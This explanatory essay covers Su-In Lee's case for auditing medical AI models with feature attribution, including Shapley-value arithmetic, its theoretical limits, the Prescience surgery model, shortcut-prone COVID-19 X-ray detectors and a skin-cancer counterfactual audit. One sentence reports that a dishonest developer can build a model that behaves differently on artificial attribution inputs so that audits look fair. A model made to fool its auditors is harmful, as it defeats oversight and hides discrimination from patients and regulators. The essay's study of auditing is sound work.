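# Su-In Lee on using feature attribution to audit clinical AI models

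## Lee's argument and the ideas it uses

A clinical AI model takes in data about a patient, such as an X-ray or a series of blood pressure readings, and returns a prediction, such as the probability of pneumonia. It learns the rule that connects the two from many past cases with known diagnoses, as training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit those cases. The finished model may be accurate and still be a "black box", meaning that even its developers cannot tell from those numbers why it gives a particular output. Explainable AI is research that tries to find out why. One of its main tools is feature attribution, which divides a model's output among its inputs and gives each input a number for its contribution. For an image, those numbers form a saliency map, a picture of the regions that most influenced the output.

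Su-In Lee is a computer scientist who holds an endowed chair at the University of Washington and leads the AIMS Lab there, which works on AI for biology and medicine. In 2017, she and Scott Lundberg, then her doctoral student, introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), a feature attribution framework that researchers now use in many fields.

Lee argues that developers, researchers or regulators should use explanation methods to audit medical models before anyone uses the models on patients. In an audit, they systematically examine what a trained model relies on.

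### The case for an audit

Lee stated this position plainly in September 2025, in a review article with Chanwoo Kim and Soham Gadgil in *Nature Reviews Bioengineering*. They argued that transparency, which means using various methods to clarify how a medical AI system reaches its outputs, is a key standard for deploying such systems. Lee told UW News about models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with near-perfect accuracy on some data sets but did far worse on images from other hospitals, because they relied on text marks in the corners of the images. "We should not just blindly trust what AI is doing," she said. She explained feature attribution with the example of a bank that feeds a customer's age, occupation and credit score to a model. An attribution method shows which factors led to the loan decision, while a black box returns only the decision. Kim described transparency more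 broadly, as openness about a model's data, training and testing, so auditing the finished model is only part of what the three want.

Lee held this view before the review. In 2021 she called explainable AI "an essential tool" for using medical imaging models safely. In *Three is a magic number* (2024), a profile by her department, the Allen School, she recalled that when others set out to make medical models more accurate, she "just didn't want to do it" because she wanted to know why a model made a given prediction. She singled out auditing among her research topics, saying it underscores "the importance of understanding AI models' reasoning processes before blindly using them".

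Lee makes this case in interviews, talks and papers, without numbering its steps. As a reconstruction, it has four premises:

1. High accuracy on data from the same source as the training data does not show that a model uses signs of disease.
2. Explanation methods can show what the model does use.
3. People with clinical knowledge can tell acceptable reliance from unacceptable reliance.
4. Doing this before deployment prevents failures that accuracy tests would miss or leave unexplained.

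The conclusion is that an audit belongs before clinical use.

Premise 1 is almost true by logic alone. Developers usually test a model on part of their data that they set aside, so if a text mark reveals the diagnosis in the training images, it also reveals it in the test images. A model that detects the mark will score at least as well as one that detects the disease.

Premise 2 introduces the mathematics and attracts most of the theoretical criticism. The need for it is easy to accept. In *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), a doctoral thesis that Lee supervised, DeGrave described the reasoning of these systems as opaque to physicians, patients, regulators and their own developers.

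Lee's slides for a talk, *Explainable, Transparent, and Trustworthy AI for Biomedicine*, give the clearest illustration of premise 3. She put a tick beside one feature that a COVID-19 model relied on, clear lung bases, and a cross beside two others, medical devices and laterality markers (the letters that tell the left side of the body from the right). Clear lung bases may count towards a negative result, but the other two should not. Her lab later applied the same kind of judgement to skin cancer. The Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) describes an audit that measured models against factors dermatologists consider clinically significant. Gadgil said in the 2025 interview that clinicians advise the lab on what to explain and tell it when an explanation is correct.

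Premise 4 matters most to the argument and needs the most evidence, because it is a comparison. A developer can also run an external test, which measures a finished model's accuracy on existing data from a hospital or source not used in training. This test may well show that a model fails, but it will not show why. If the second hospital marks its images the same way as the first, a model that relies on those marks will pass.

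### Confounding, shortcuts and bias

Suppose that every X-ray of a COVID-19 patient in a training set comes from one hospital, and every X-ray of a patient without the disease from another. Any difference between the two hospitals, such as image contrast, is then linked to the diagnosis. This is confounding, a link between an input and a diagnosis that comes from a third factor, here the hospital. Joseph Janizek, a member of Lee's lab, told the Allen School (2021) that this extreme form is "worst-case confounding", and that techniques that correct for weaker links fail when the link is perfect.

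A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. If one of the two hospitals prints a text marker in the corner of its X-rays, the marker is a shortcut. Confounding in the data creates shortcuts, and it does harm when a model's output comes to depend on them.

A shortcut is sometimes hard to distinguish from a legitimate clue. Alex DeGrave, who led the X-ray study with Janizek, described to the Allen School a system that infers from an X-ray that the patient is elderly and therefore raises the probability of COVID-19. He said such a shortcut "is not wrong per se", since the disease was more common in older patients. But a physician expects an X-ray finding to be based on patterns of disease in the image, and a physician who has already accounted for the patient's age would count it twice.

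Bias is a systematic difference in a model's errors between groups of patients. A model that misses pneumonia more often in women's X-rays than in men's is biased, whatever the cause. Five radiology societies warned in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that bias is more likely when the training data do not represent the patients on whom a hospital uses the system. A shortcut can produce bias, but a model can have either one without the other. It might rely only on lung tissue and still do worse for women because few of its training images came from women, or it might rely on a text marker and fail equally for everyone. Attribution can reveal the model's reliance on the marker, but finding bias requires comparing error rates between groups.

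### Shapley values, with a worked example

SHAP takes its arithmetic from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a payoff among players who earned it together. For feature attribution, the inputs are the players and the model's output is the payoff. The formula, with minor changes of notation, is the one that Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, a paper from Lee's group, give:

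$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{p!}\sum_{R}\bigl(v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\bigr)$$

Here $\phi_i$ (phi) is the Shapley value of input $i$, the credit it receives. There are $p$ inputs, which can be added in $p!$ different orders, and $\sum_R$ is the sum over every order $R$. The set $S^R$ contains the inputs that come before $i$ in order $R$, and $S^R \cup \{i\}$ is the same set with $i$ added. The model's output when only the inputs in a set $S$ are present is $v(S)$. The bracket is the change in output when $i$ is added to the inputs before it, and the Shapley value is the average of that change over all orders.

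An invented pneumonia model has two inputs: a text marker in the corner of the X-ray, and an opacity, a pale patch in the lung that can be a sign of pneumonia. The model outputs 0.50 with neither present, 0.90 with only the marker, 0.60 with only the opacity, and 0.95 with both.

The marker and the opacity can be added in two orders. If the marker comes first, it raises the output from 0.50 to 0.90, a change of 0.40. If it comes second, it raises the output from 0.60 to 0.95, a change of 0.35. Its credit is the average of the two changes, 0.375. The opacity adds 0.10 when it comes first and 0.05 when it comes second, so its credit is 0.075. The two credits sum to 0.45, the total rise from 0.50 to 0.95.

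The Shapley value is the only way of dividing the total that satisfies all three properties listed in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020). Two inputs that always add the same amount get equal credit (symmetry). An input that never adds anything gets no credit (dummy). If two games are added together, each input's credit in the combined game is the sum of its credits in the two games (additivity).

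The number of outputs required doubles with each added input. Two inputs require four outputs, one for each possible set of inputs, and twenty require more than a million. An X-ray has far more than twenty pixels, so practical methods estimate the values.

### What attribution leaves open

In the example, the marker gets five times as much credit as the opacity. This is a fact about the model, not evidence that printed letters cause pneumonia or that opacities are a poor sign of it. The distinction matters especially for Lee's work because she uses attribution both to audit models and to look for the genes that drive diseases such as Alzheimer's, and only the second purpose is about the disease itself.

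A Shapley value is easy to misread, even as a description of the model. Kumar and colleagues give the one-input model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ varies around an average of 0. For a person with $x = 1$, the output and the Shapley value of $x$ are both 2. Raising $x$ would lower the output, because 2 is the maximum, but a reader might take the positive Shapley value to mean that a higher $x$ would raise the output further.

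A deeper difficulty is hidden in the words "when only the inputs in the set are present". A model needs a complete image, so something has to stand in for the missing part. In the worked example the absent marker was simply erased. There are other ways, and they give other answers. Suppose that half the training images have both the marker and the opacity and the other half have neither:

| What replaces an absent input | Output, neither known | Output, marker known | Output, opacity known | Output, both known | Credit to marker | Credit to opacity |
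|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the input is erased | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| The input from a random training image | 0.725 | 0.925 | 0.775 | 0.95 | 0.1875 | 0.0375 |
| The input from a training image that matches the known one | 0.725 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.1125 | 0.1125 |

The model is the same in every row. The marker still gets five times the credit of the opacity when replacements come from random images, but the two get equal credit when replacements come from matching images, because every training image with a marker also has an opacity. An auditor who used matching images would wrongly conclude that the model relies on the lung as much as on the printed letters.

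Researchers call the random replacement interventional and the matching replacement observational (or conditional). Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22, because observational values can give credit to an input that the model never uses, while interventional values require running the model on unrealistic combinations of inputs that its training didn't prepare it for. They cite Slack and colleagues, who showed that a dishonest developer can exploit this second problem, which is a serious matter for anyone auditing another company's product. The developer can build a model that discriminates on real cases but behaves differently on the artificial ones, so that the attributions look fair.

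Chen and colleagues replied that neither method is right in general and that the choice depends on the question. They supported this with two experiments:

- They trained a model on data from a lending site to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top ones to the average. Changes that followed the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than changes that followed the observational one.
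- They took real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Here the observational ranking recovered more of the true genes.

The interventional values were "true to the model" and the observational ones "true to the data". An audit examines the model, so by this reasoning it should use interventional values, which Chen and colleagues also recommend for most uses of explainable AI. They note one exception relevant to auditors, which is that observational values can reveal that a model depends indirectly, through other inputs, on a sensitive characteristic its developers left out.

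It is a good answer to the question of which method to choose, but it does less to solve the problem of artificial combinations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution works best when the inputs are independent of one another. Under worst-case confounding, when an audit is most needed, the inputs are far from independent, so the attributions are among the least reliable. In the table, no training image has a marker without an opacity, so the outputs 0.90 and 0.60 come from kinds of image that were absent from the training data.

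Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, press a more general objection. Their theorem covers any method that is complete, meaning that the credits sum to the difference between the output for this patient and the average output over a baseline set of cases, and linear, meaning roughly that when a model just adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's credit depends on its own function alone. SHAP is both. For model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, they prove that one can choose any credit and any local behaviour and find a model that has both. One model may ignore small changes to a watermark on an X-ray and another may react strongly to them, while the watermark gets the same credit in each. Someone who judges by the credit alone therefore faces the limit

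$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

where sensitivity is the worst-case chance of flagging a model that does react, and specificity the worst-case chance of clearing one that does not. A coin toss achieves as much. The cause is the baseline: what the model does on cases far from this patient changes the credit, even if its behaviour near the patient stays the same.

A theorem about worst cases might not matter for the models people train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ten neural networks for each data set. SHAP performed about as well as random guessing. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case could do better on tables of data, but no method they tried beat guessing on images.

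Some of this applies to Lee's proposal. In the image experiments, each feature was a single pixel, and the researchers varied it by up to a tenth of its range. An auditor usually has a coarser question, which is what happens to the output if the whole marker disappears. In the worked example, the credit of 0.375 is the average of two real answers to that question, 0.40 and 0.35. But if the marker had raised the output by 0.40 in one order and lowered it by 0.40 in the other, the average would have hidden both effects by giving the marker a credit of zero.

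Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then querying the model many times, changing the feature and recording the output each time. For a marker that the auditor already suspects, this seems plainly better than a Shapley value, because the auditor can simply compare 0.95 with 0.60. Attribution is more useful earlier, when nobody knows which part of the image to suspect, though a misleading map will then direct the auditor to the wrong part. Lee's own plans have moved in a similar direction. The abstract of her NIH grant, *XAI-TRUST* (2024), acknowledges that crediting individual pixels prevents a clear understanding of a model's reasoning, and proposes editing medically meaningful concepts in images and examining how the output changes. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) also supports using units larger than pixels. It proves that standard attribution can fail even for very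 simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that crediting groups of features can avoid this failure.

Calculating attributions more accurately can't settle whether a model should rely on a feature. If the names "marker" and "opacity" were swapped in the example, every number would stay the same, but a bad model would become a fairly good one. The person reading the numbers has to make that judgment, and Kumar and colleagues cite discouraging evidence about how well people do so. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood what a SHAP analysis represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Passi and Jackson watched managers at a company approve a model because its most heavily weighted features matched their intuitions. When other features looked odd, a data scientist reminded the managers that models do not approach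 data as humans do. If reviewers accept both expected and odd features in this way, no attribution will lead them to reject a model.

These findings come from data scientists and managers, not physicians, so they do not refute the claim that clinicians can sort good reasons from bad. They do suggest that clinicians need some protection from hindsight. A radiologist who, before seeing any attributions, writes down which parts of an X-ray a model may use is harder to persuade afterwards that other parts are acceptable.

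## What attribution revealed in surgery records and COVID-19 X-rays

By 2017, Lee's group had already asked doctors to commit themselves in advance, but for a project with a different purpose. That project, Prescience, predicts low blood oxygen during surgery and shows the anaesthesiologist which factors raise the risk. Lee told the University of Washington (2018) that she and Lundberg began by asking anaesthesiologists what they needed, and that a prediction alone did not satisfy them: "We want to know why." Prescience's explanations were meant to inform doctors during surgery, but over the next few years the lab used the same calculations to examine the models themselves.

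### Prescience

Low blood oxygen, or hypoxaemia, can harm the heart and the brain. A sensor shows the oxygen level throughout an operation, but the doctor can react only once it has fallen. *Explainable machine learning predictions to help anesthesiologists prevent hypoxemia during surgery* describes a model designed to give an earlier warning, which Lundberg, Nair and colleagues trained and tested on records of 53,126 procedures at two hospitals. Before an operation, the model estimates the risk that hypoxaemia will occur at some point during it. During the operation, it estimates the risk that oxygen saturation will drop to 92% or lower within five minutes. The model adds up the outputs of more than a thousand small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the ones before. That is too many trees for anyone to work out the reason for a prediction by reading them.

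The paper gives the example of a 57-year-old patient with liver cancer, whose odds of hypoxaemia in the next five minutes are 2.4 times the typical odds. A high body mass index multiplies the odds by 1.9, and a low tidal volume (the amount of gas breathed out per breath) multiplies them by 1.4. A normal pulse lowers them, with a factor of 0.75. All the other inputs together contribute a factor of 1.2:

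$$1.9 \times 1.4 \times 0.75 \times 1.2 = 2.394 \approx 2.4$$

These factors multiply because Prescience calculates its Shapley values on the logarithm of the odds and those values add up. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If the typical chance were 2%, odds 2.4 times as high would mean a chance of about 4.7%.

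The breakdown is useful because an anaesthesiologist can adjust the ventilator during surgery but can't change the patient's body mass index. Lundberg and colleagues calculated that about a fifth of the model's risk prediction comes from drugs and settings the anaesthesiologist controls. As with any attribution, the factor of 1.4 does not prove that raising the tidal volume would keep this patient's oxygen up.

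To test Prescience, the researchers replayed recorded operations to five anaesthesiologists, who rated the risk in 198 cases before surgery and at 523 moments during it. Each doctor had Prescience's help with about half of the cases and only the ordinary records for the rest, so nobody judged the same case twice. The researchers deliberately chose difficult moments during surgery, when the patient's oxygen had been steady for ten minutes and then either dropped or stayed up.

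The researchers scored the ratings by AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones. The AUC equals the probability that the predictor gave a higher risk to a random case in which hypoxaemia followed than to a random case in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Who made the prediction | AUC before surgery | AUC during surgery |
|---|---|---|
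| Anaesthesiologists alone | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Anaesthesiologists with Prescience | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Prescience alone | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The University of Washington announced the doctors' gains as 16 percent and 12 percent. These are differences in AUC of 0.16 and 0.12, and do not mean that the doctors caught 16 or 12 more cases in every hundred. The estimate that doctors could anticipate 2.4 million more episodes each year in the United States depends on two assumptions: that they now anticipate 15% of episodes, and that the replay results would hold in live surgery. The researchers wanted prospective trials to test the second assumption.

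The gain is large, but it can't be credited to the explanations, because the doctors saw the predicted risk and its explanation together, and no group saw the risk alone. The table suggests that the predicted risk alone could account for the whole gain, since a doctor who copied it would have scored higher than the assisted doctors did. Lundberg and colleagues observed that when the anaesthesiologists moved their estimates away from the model's, they were more likely to be wrong than right. This test does not show that the explanations helped them see when to overrule the model.

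### First checks on a model

A less prominent part of the same paper gives better evidence for Lee's later argument. The researchers averaged the attributions over many operations to see what the model relied on in general. Before using Prescience, four anaesthesiologists had listed the factors they thought most important. Their ranking and the model's agreed fairly well, but lung disease and asthma, which the doctors ranked second and fourth for predictions before surgery, had little effect on the model's predictions. The hospitals' records captured these conditions poorly. A reviewer who looked only at the model's top inputs, without a list made beforehand to compare them with, could easily have missed this gap because none of those inputs would have looked wrong.

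The attributions also showed that predictions before surgery depended heavily on which of the two hospitals the patient was in. One is a major trauma centre, and badly injured patients are more prone to hypoxaemia, so the hospital's identity carried some medical information, though it would not help the model in a third hospital. Lundberg and colleagues treated this dependence mainly as a finding about patients, where an auditor might have called it a shortcut. They suggested that hospitals with sicker patients may need different resources. Once an operation was under way, the hospital had no significant effect on the predictions, presumably because the live measurements already reflected the difference between the patients.

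They were more suspicious of the results for oxygen settings. Here they used a simpler technique than attribution, varying one input at a time and plotting the predicted risk. The risk rose when the gas a patient breathed contained less than 40% oxygen, and they suggested that the routine practice of keeping it near 30% may be harmful. But the risk also rose at high oxygen levels, which is odd for a treatment that supplies oxygen. They warned that residual confounding could explain this, because patients may still differ in ways the model can't adjust for using the records. Anaesthesiologists probably give the most oxygen to the patients who worry them most. If confounding distorts the results at high oxygen levels, it may also distort them at low levels, which weakens the case against the 30% setting.

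Doctors' actions also affect the model by preventing the outcome it is trained to predict. If anaesthesiologists usually step in when they see a certain pattern, few of those patients develop hypoxaemia, and the model learns to predict low risk for that pattern. A patient with a low predicted risk may therefore still need treatment. Lundberg and colleagues hoped that the explanations would let doctors notice when a prediction depended on their own usual response. This is close to an audit, done one patient at a time by a doctor who is busy with the operation. The replay did not measure whether doctors could do it.

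These findings depend on the attributions describing the model correctly. To check this, the researchers replaced one input at a time with values from other cases and compared the change in output with the Shapley value. The two were closely correlated, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for) of 0.92 for exhaled carbon dioxide and 0.81 for the oxygen setting. This supports the calculation but doesn't address the problem of artificial combinations of inputs, because both methods fill in missing inputs from other patients.

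### Tracing errors after deployment

In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) showed that the method can divide up a model's error as well as its output. They introduced TreeExplainer, an algorithm that calculates Shapley values exactly for models made of decision trees. A tree uses only the inputs at its branching points, and TreeExplainer uses this structure to keep the work from doubling with every added input. Estimating the values by sampling would have taken almost two days of processor time for one of the group's kidney-disease data sets.

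In a hypothetical example of error attribution, a model predicts how long an operation will take, and the operation takes 100 minutes. Without the operating room as an input, the model predicts 110 minutes, for a squared error of $10^2 = 100$. With the room, it predicts 102 minutes, and the squared error falls to 4. The room has changed the error by −96, so it helps. Now suppose someone swaps two room labels in the hospital's database. The model receives the wrong room and predicts 125 minutes, for a squared error of 625. The room has now changed the error by +525, so it makes the prediction worse. The room's Shapley value is an average of such changes, and plotting it over months shows when the input stops helping.

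Lundberg and colleagues tried this on 147,000 hospital procedures, with 2,185 inputs for each. They trained a model on the first year of data to predict how long a procedure would take, then ran it on the following three years as if a hospital were using it. The plots exposed one fault that they had planted and two problems that they had not known about:

- **Swapped rooms.** Two-thirds of the way through the data, the researchers swapped the labels of operating rooms 6 and 13. The model's overall error gave no sign of it, because few procedures took place in those rooms. The plot for room 6 moved clearly from helping to harming.
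- **A blank field.** The error credited to general anaesthesia jumped soon after the simulated deployment began. When the researchers went back to the hospital's records, they found that a broken link in the software had left the type of anaesthesia blank for some procedures at one hospital.
- **A faster operation.** One input recorded whether the patient was having an ablation for atrial fibrillation, a procedure that treats an irregular heartbeat by scarring heart tissue. It lowered the error at first and raised it by the end. New catheters and changes in staffing had shortened the procedure, so the model's estimates had become too long.

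The swapped rooms extend premise 1 by showing that a good overall score can hide a serious fault in a small part of the data, even after a model is in use. Lundberg and colleagues add that tracking only how often each input value occurs would miss the swap if the two rooms were equally busy. The blank field is weaker evidence for the method's value, because a simple count of missing entries would probably have caught it.

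This method is harder to apply to diagnosis because calculating an error requires the right answer. A hospital learns how long an operation took on the same day but may wait months to learn whether a patient had cancer. An audit before clinical use therefore needs old records with known outcomes, like the ones in this simulation. Another limit is that the plots show only which input was involved, so people had to find the cause. For the ablations, this meant learning about catheters and staff rotas.

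### COVID-19 X-rays

In the first year of the pandemic, researchers published many models that appeared to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with great accuracy. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2021) examined whether such models detected the disease at all. Few X-rays of the new disease existed, so developers often took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. This is the worst-case confounding that Janizek described, in which a model can succeed by learning to recognise the collection.

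Lee overstated one point when she later told UW News, in *Transparency in medical AI systems is vital, UW researchers say* (2025), that the lab had shown that "hundreds of these models were wrong". This sounds as if the lab had tested hundreds of published models, but the hundreds were its own. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that researchers usually published instructions for making a model instead of the trained model, and that the same instructions can produce many different models because training involves chance. The team therefore designed one model to represent those in dozens of studies and made many variations on it. The results are evidence against a common way of building these models, and they make it likely that the published models had the same fault, but they don't prove that any particular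 one did. Testing many variants also has an advantage over testing a single published model, because a failure they all share is hard to blame on one unlucky training run.

The team tested the models internally, on images held back from the collection used for training, and then externally, on images that stood in for new hospitals. The models did very well on the internal test and much worse on the external one. The Allen School reported that their accuracy fell "by half" but did not name the measure, so the size of the drop is unclear. If AUC fell from 1 to 0.5, the model would be guessing, but if only its advantage over guessing halved, the AUC would still be 0.75. Either way, the drop is direct evidence for premise 1.

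The team then trained models on a second collection, whose images all came from a single region. These models also did worse on outside images, even though confounding should have been less of a problem. Training on images from similar sources therefore does not guarantee that a model will avoid shortcuts.

The team had discovered the models' failure without using an explanation method, but the failure alone did not establish its cause. The models might have learned real signs of disease that look different on another hospital's equipment, or the outside patients might have been less ill. DeGrave and colleagues then used explanation methods in three ways to find out what the models had relied on.

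The lab started with saliency maps. Some highlighted the lungs, as a doctor would hope, but others highlighted the letters that mark left and right, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm. Janizek told the Allen School that a model might appear to behave well on a handful of X-rays and that the problems became clear only over many. This is a practical warning about premise 2, since anyone who wanted to approve a model could have chosen a few maps that made it look good. Saliency maps have other limits, which became more important in the lab's work on skin cancer.

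The team also used generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network alters images and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones, which pushes the first to make more convincing changes. They used these networks to make COVID-19-negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones look negative. The audited models typically changed their predictions when given the altered images, and DeGrave concluded that the models used the features the networks had altered. This inference is sound for the alterations as a group, but an altered X-ray may differ from the original in its markers, contrast and lungs all at once, so a changed prediction does not show which difference mattered.

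Saliency maps had helped direct the researchers to the written text on the X-rays. They then took pairs of images, one positive and one negative, swapped the text between them by hand, and found that the models' performance depended on the text. This is the most convincing of the three results because only the text changed. It is also the kind of direct query that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend.

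The models also used the patient's position, which is harder to judge than a printed letter. Very ill patients often have their X-rays taken in bed, so position may indicate how ill a patient is, but it is little help in identifying the disease.

### What the explanations added

The COVID-19 study supports premise 2 well, as long as "explanation methods" includes editing images as well as attribution. It supports premise 4 less strongly, because the external test had already revealed the failure. The explanations then identified specific faults behind the poor score that someone could try to fix. They would have mattered more if no external images had been available.

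Other researchers' results show why an audit could not have replaced the external test. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux used one network to pick out the lungs and another to classify the X-ray. Their attribution maps highlighted areas that radiologists also considered potentially important, yet their experiments still showed signs that the results depended on which database the images came from. An auditor who had only the maps might well have passed this model. Attribution maps show which parts of an image a model uses, but a model that uses the lungs can still be responding to the contrast or sharpness of the image there.

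Researchers can find some shortcuts without explaining a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each respond to one kind of shortcut. The researchers tested whether each detector could separate the positive from the negative images in a data set. An AUC clearly different from 0.5 means that a model could exploit the shortcut. They found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. The check needs few resources and can be done before training a diagnostic model, but it finds only the shortcuts that someone thought to build a detector for.

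Researchers who already suspect a particular shortcut can use an even simpler test, which is to exclude the images that contain it. A patient with a collapsed lung often has a chest drain, a tube that doctors insert as treatment, and a model can learn to detect the tube. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) reports that performance on two large X-ray collections fell when the researchers excluded images with drains. Such a model works best on patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and treated, and who therefore need it least.

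These findings do not show that an audit has protected a patient from a COVID-19 model. DeGrave told the Allen School that clinical use of these models was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors relied on laboratory tests and hospitals feared liability. Several hospitals deployed one model, COVID-Net, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

Much of the team's advice concerns data. Janizek told Physics World that changing a model's architecture had little effect on performance, while better data had a large effect. He and DeGrave recommended that researchers collect images prospectively, with the model's purpose in mind, and that every hospital contribute both positive and negative cases. This addresses the cause of worst-case confounding. If a hospital prints the same marker on the X-rays of sick and healthy patients, the marker no longer indicates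 the diagnosis. Adding more images from badly matched sources would not remove the confounding. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* attributes much of the lack of clinically viable COVID-19 models a year into the pandemic to shortcuts, and notes that adding data does not necessarily help.

DeGrave and Janizek also wanted clinicians to help design studies and identify likely confounders, and they wanted an audit before anyone used a model elsewhere. They did not think these measures would be enough. Even if every hospital supplies both kinds of case, the sicker patients at each may still be X-rayed lying down, so the patient's position could remain a confounder.

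## Why the skin-cancer audit went beyond attribution

A saliency map could point to the printed letters on a COVID-19 X-ray because they sit in a corner, well away from the lungs. But a mole's darkness, redness and mixture of colours occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the mole does not show which of them the classifier uses. Lee gave this as her reason for looking beyond saliency maps in dermatology. She told the Allen School in 2024 that the maps are good enough for many purposes, but that skin images involve attributes that overlap and differ in texture and tone. "Saliency maps are not suited to capturing these medically relevant factors," she said.

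Lee's group tried feature attribution first. *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a May 2023 preprint by DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, describes running three attribution methods on skin images. One was Kernel SHAP, a version of Lee's own framework that estimates Shapley values by sampling, which took about an hour of computing per image. The results showed only that the classifier might be concentrating on the lesion, and even that depended on the method. The group therefore built the audit on counterfactual images, which are realistic altered versions of an image that change a model's answer. The final article, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in December 2023.

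### Five classifiers and ten generators

The team audited five classifiers on the task of distinguishing melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer, from harmless growths that look like it. Some of the images were ordinary photographs, and others were dermoscopic, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin.

| Classifier | Origin | Images used in training |
|---|---|---|
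| DeepDerm | Reproduction of a well-known academic model | Both kinds |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; European regulators approved a later version | Photographs |
| Scanoma | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection (SSCD) | Smartphone app | Unpublished |
| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller remake of the model that won a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic |

In a 2025 interview with UW News, Lee described all five models as available in app stores, but only Scanoma and SSCD were consumer apps. The team extracted the models for those two from their Android installation files. Developers of several other prominent systems declined to share their models, so outside auditors may never be able to examine the most important ones.

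For each classifier, the team trained one generator on dermoscopic images and another on photographs, ten in all. The generators are adversarial networks, like the ones that altered X-rays in the COVID-19 study. Training each one reduces a penalty with three parts:

$$L_G = L_{\text{GAN}} + 3L_{\text{rec}} + L_f$$

The term $L_f$ grows when the classifier's output for the altered image misses its target, which was 0.05 for a "benign" version and 0.95 for a "malignant" one. $L_{\text{GAN}}$ grows when a second network can tell the altered image from a real one. $L_{\text{rec}}$ grows when the generator cannot turn the altered image back into the original, which limits how much the generator changes the image. The classifier stays fixed throughout. The team chose the weight of 3 by eye, lowering it from the 100 used in earlier work until people could see the differences.

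Each original image then had a "benign" and a "malignant" version. The team discarded pairs that fell on the same side of the classifier's decision threshold, and dermatologists rejected images with visible flaws. The team kept an original only if its pairs passed for all five classifiers. Of 889 photographs, 92 passed, and the team used 100 dermoscopic images to match. The filter allows a fair comparison between classifiers, but it also limits the results to the kind of image that the generators handle well.

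Two dermatologists, each with six years' experience, judged the pairs independently. Both were members of the research team, so it was important that the software hid which version was which and shuffled the pairs from different classifiers together. The dermatologists chose the image that looked more like a melanoma, then recorded every difference they saw. For the first 100 pairs, each of them described the differences in free text. The team grouped these answers into a preset list for the remaining pairs, but the dermatologists could still type in anything new.

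Finally, the team counted how often the dermatologists had noted each difference, and in which direction. The 192 originals and five classifiers gave 960 pairs. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so all 960 would have taken each dermatologist roughly 24 hours. That is not much time for a company that wants to sell a medical product, though training a single generator took between a week and a month on one graphics card.

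### What the classifiers relied on

Lesion darkness ranked first among the influential attributes for all five classifiers, on both kinds of image, and the dermatologists noted it in most image pairs. Dermatologists also use several of the other influential attributes, including irregular pigment networks and a bluish-white veil over the lesion. The skin around the lesion influenced the classifiers too, but they often differed in how they used it.

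| Attribute | Direction of its effect | Medical standing |
|---|---|---|
| Darker lesion | Malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | Recognised sign |
| More colours in the lesion | Usually malignant | Recognised sign |
| Brown spots on surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | In no melanoma guideline, but may reflect sun exposure |
| Hair on surrounding skin | Usually benign in dermoscopic images, sometimes malignant in photographs | May hint at the lesion's place on the body |
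| Net-like texture of surrounding skin | Benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No established use |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | Probably lighting or colour balance |

ModelDerm's exception has a likely explanation, because its developers had trained it only on photographs.

Premise 3, that clinicians can sort acceptable from unacceptable reliance, held in the clearest cases. A darker lesion is a good reason to suspect melanoma, and DeGrave and colleagues called the dependence on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable. But they described the relevance of many other attributes as debatable. Brown spots near a lesion, for example, can be a sign of sun damage, which a study cited in DeGrave's thesis found to be more common around melanomas than around benign moles. A dermatologist who had ruled out the surrounding skin in advance would have rejected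 an informative feature. Listing acceptable features beforehand protects a reviewer from hindsight, but it can also exclude features whose medical relevance is not yet known.

A second result shows a risk in approving models by how closely they match a doctor's judgement. When the dermatologists chose the more suspicious image in each pair, their choices agreed best with Scanoma's, although other classifiers were more accurate. An auditor who ranked the five classifiers by this agreement would have put a less accurate one first.

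The pairs are more clearly useful for explaining individual mistakes. Scanoma called two harmless lesions malignant, and an accuracy score would count the two errors the same way. It misjudged the first partly because the lesion was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists on the team said they would have ordered a biopsy too. It misjudged the second partly because the surrounding skin lacked a net-like texture, which is a much worse reason.

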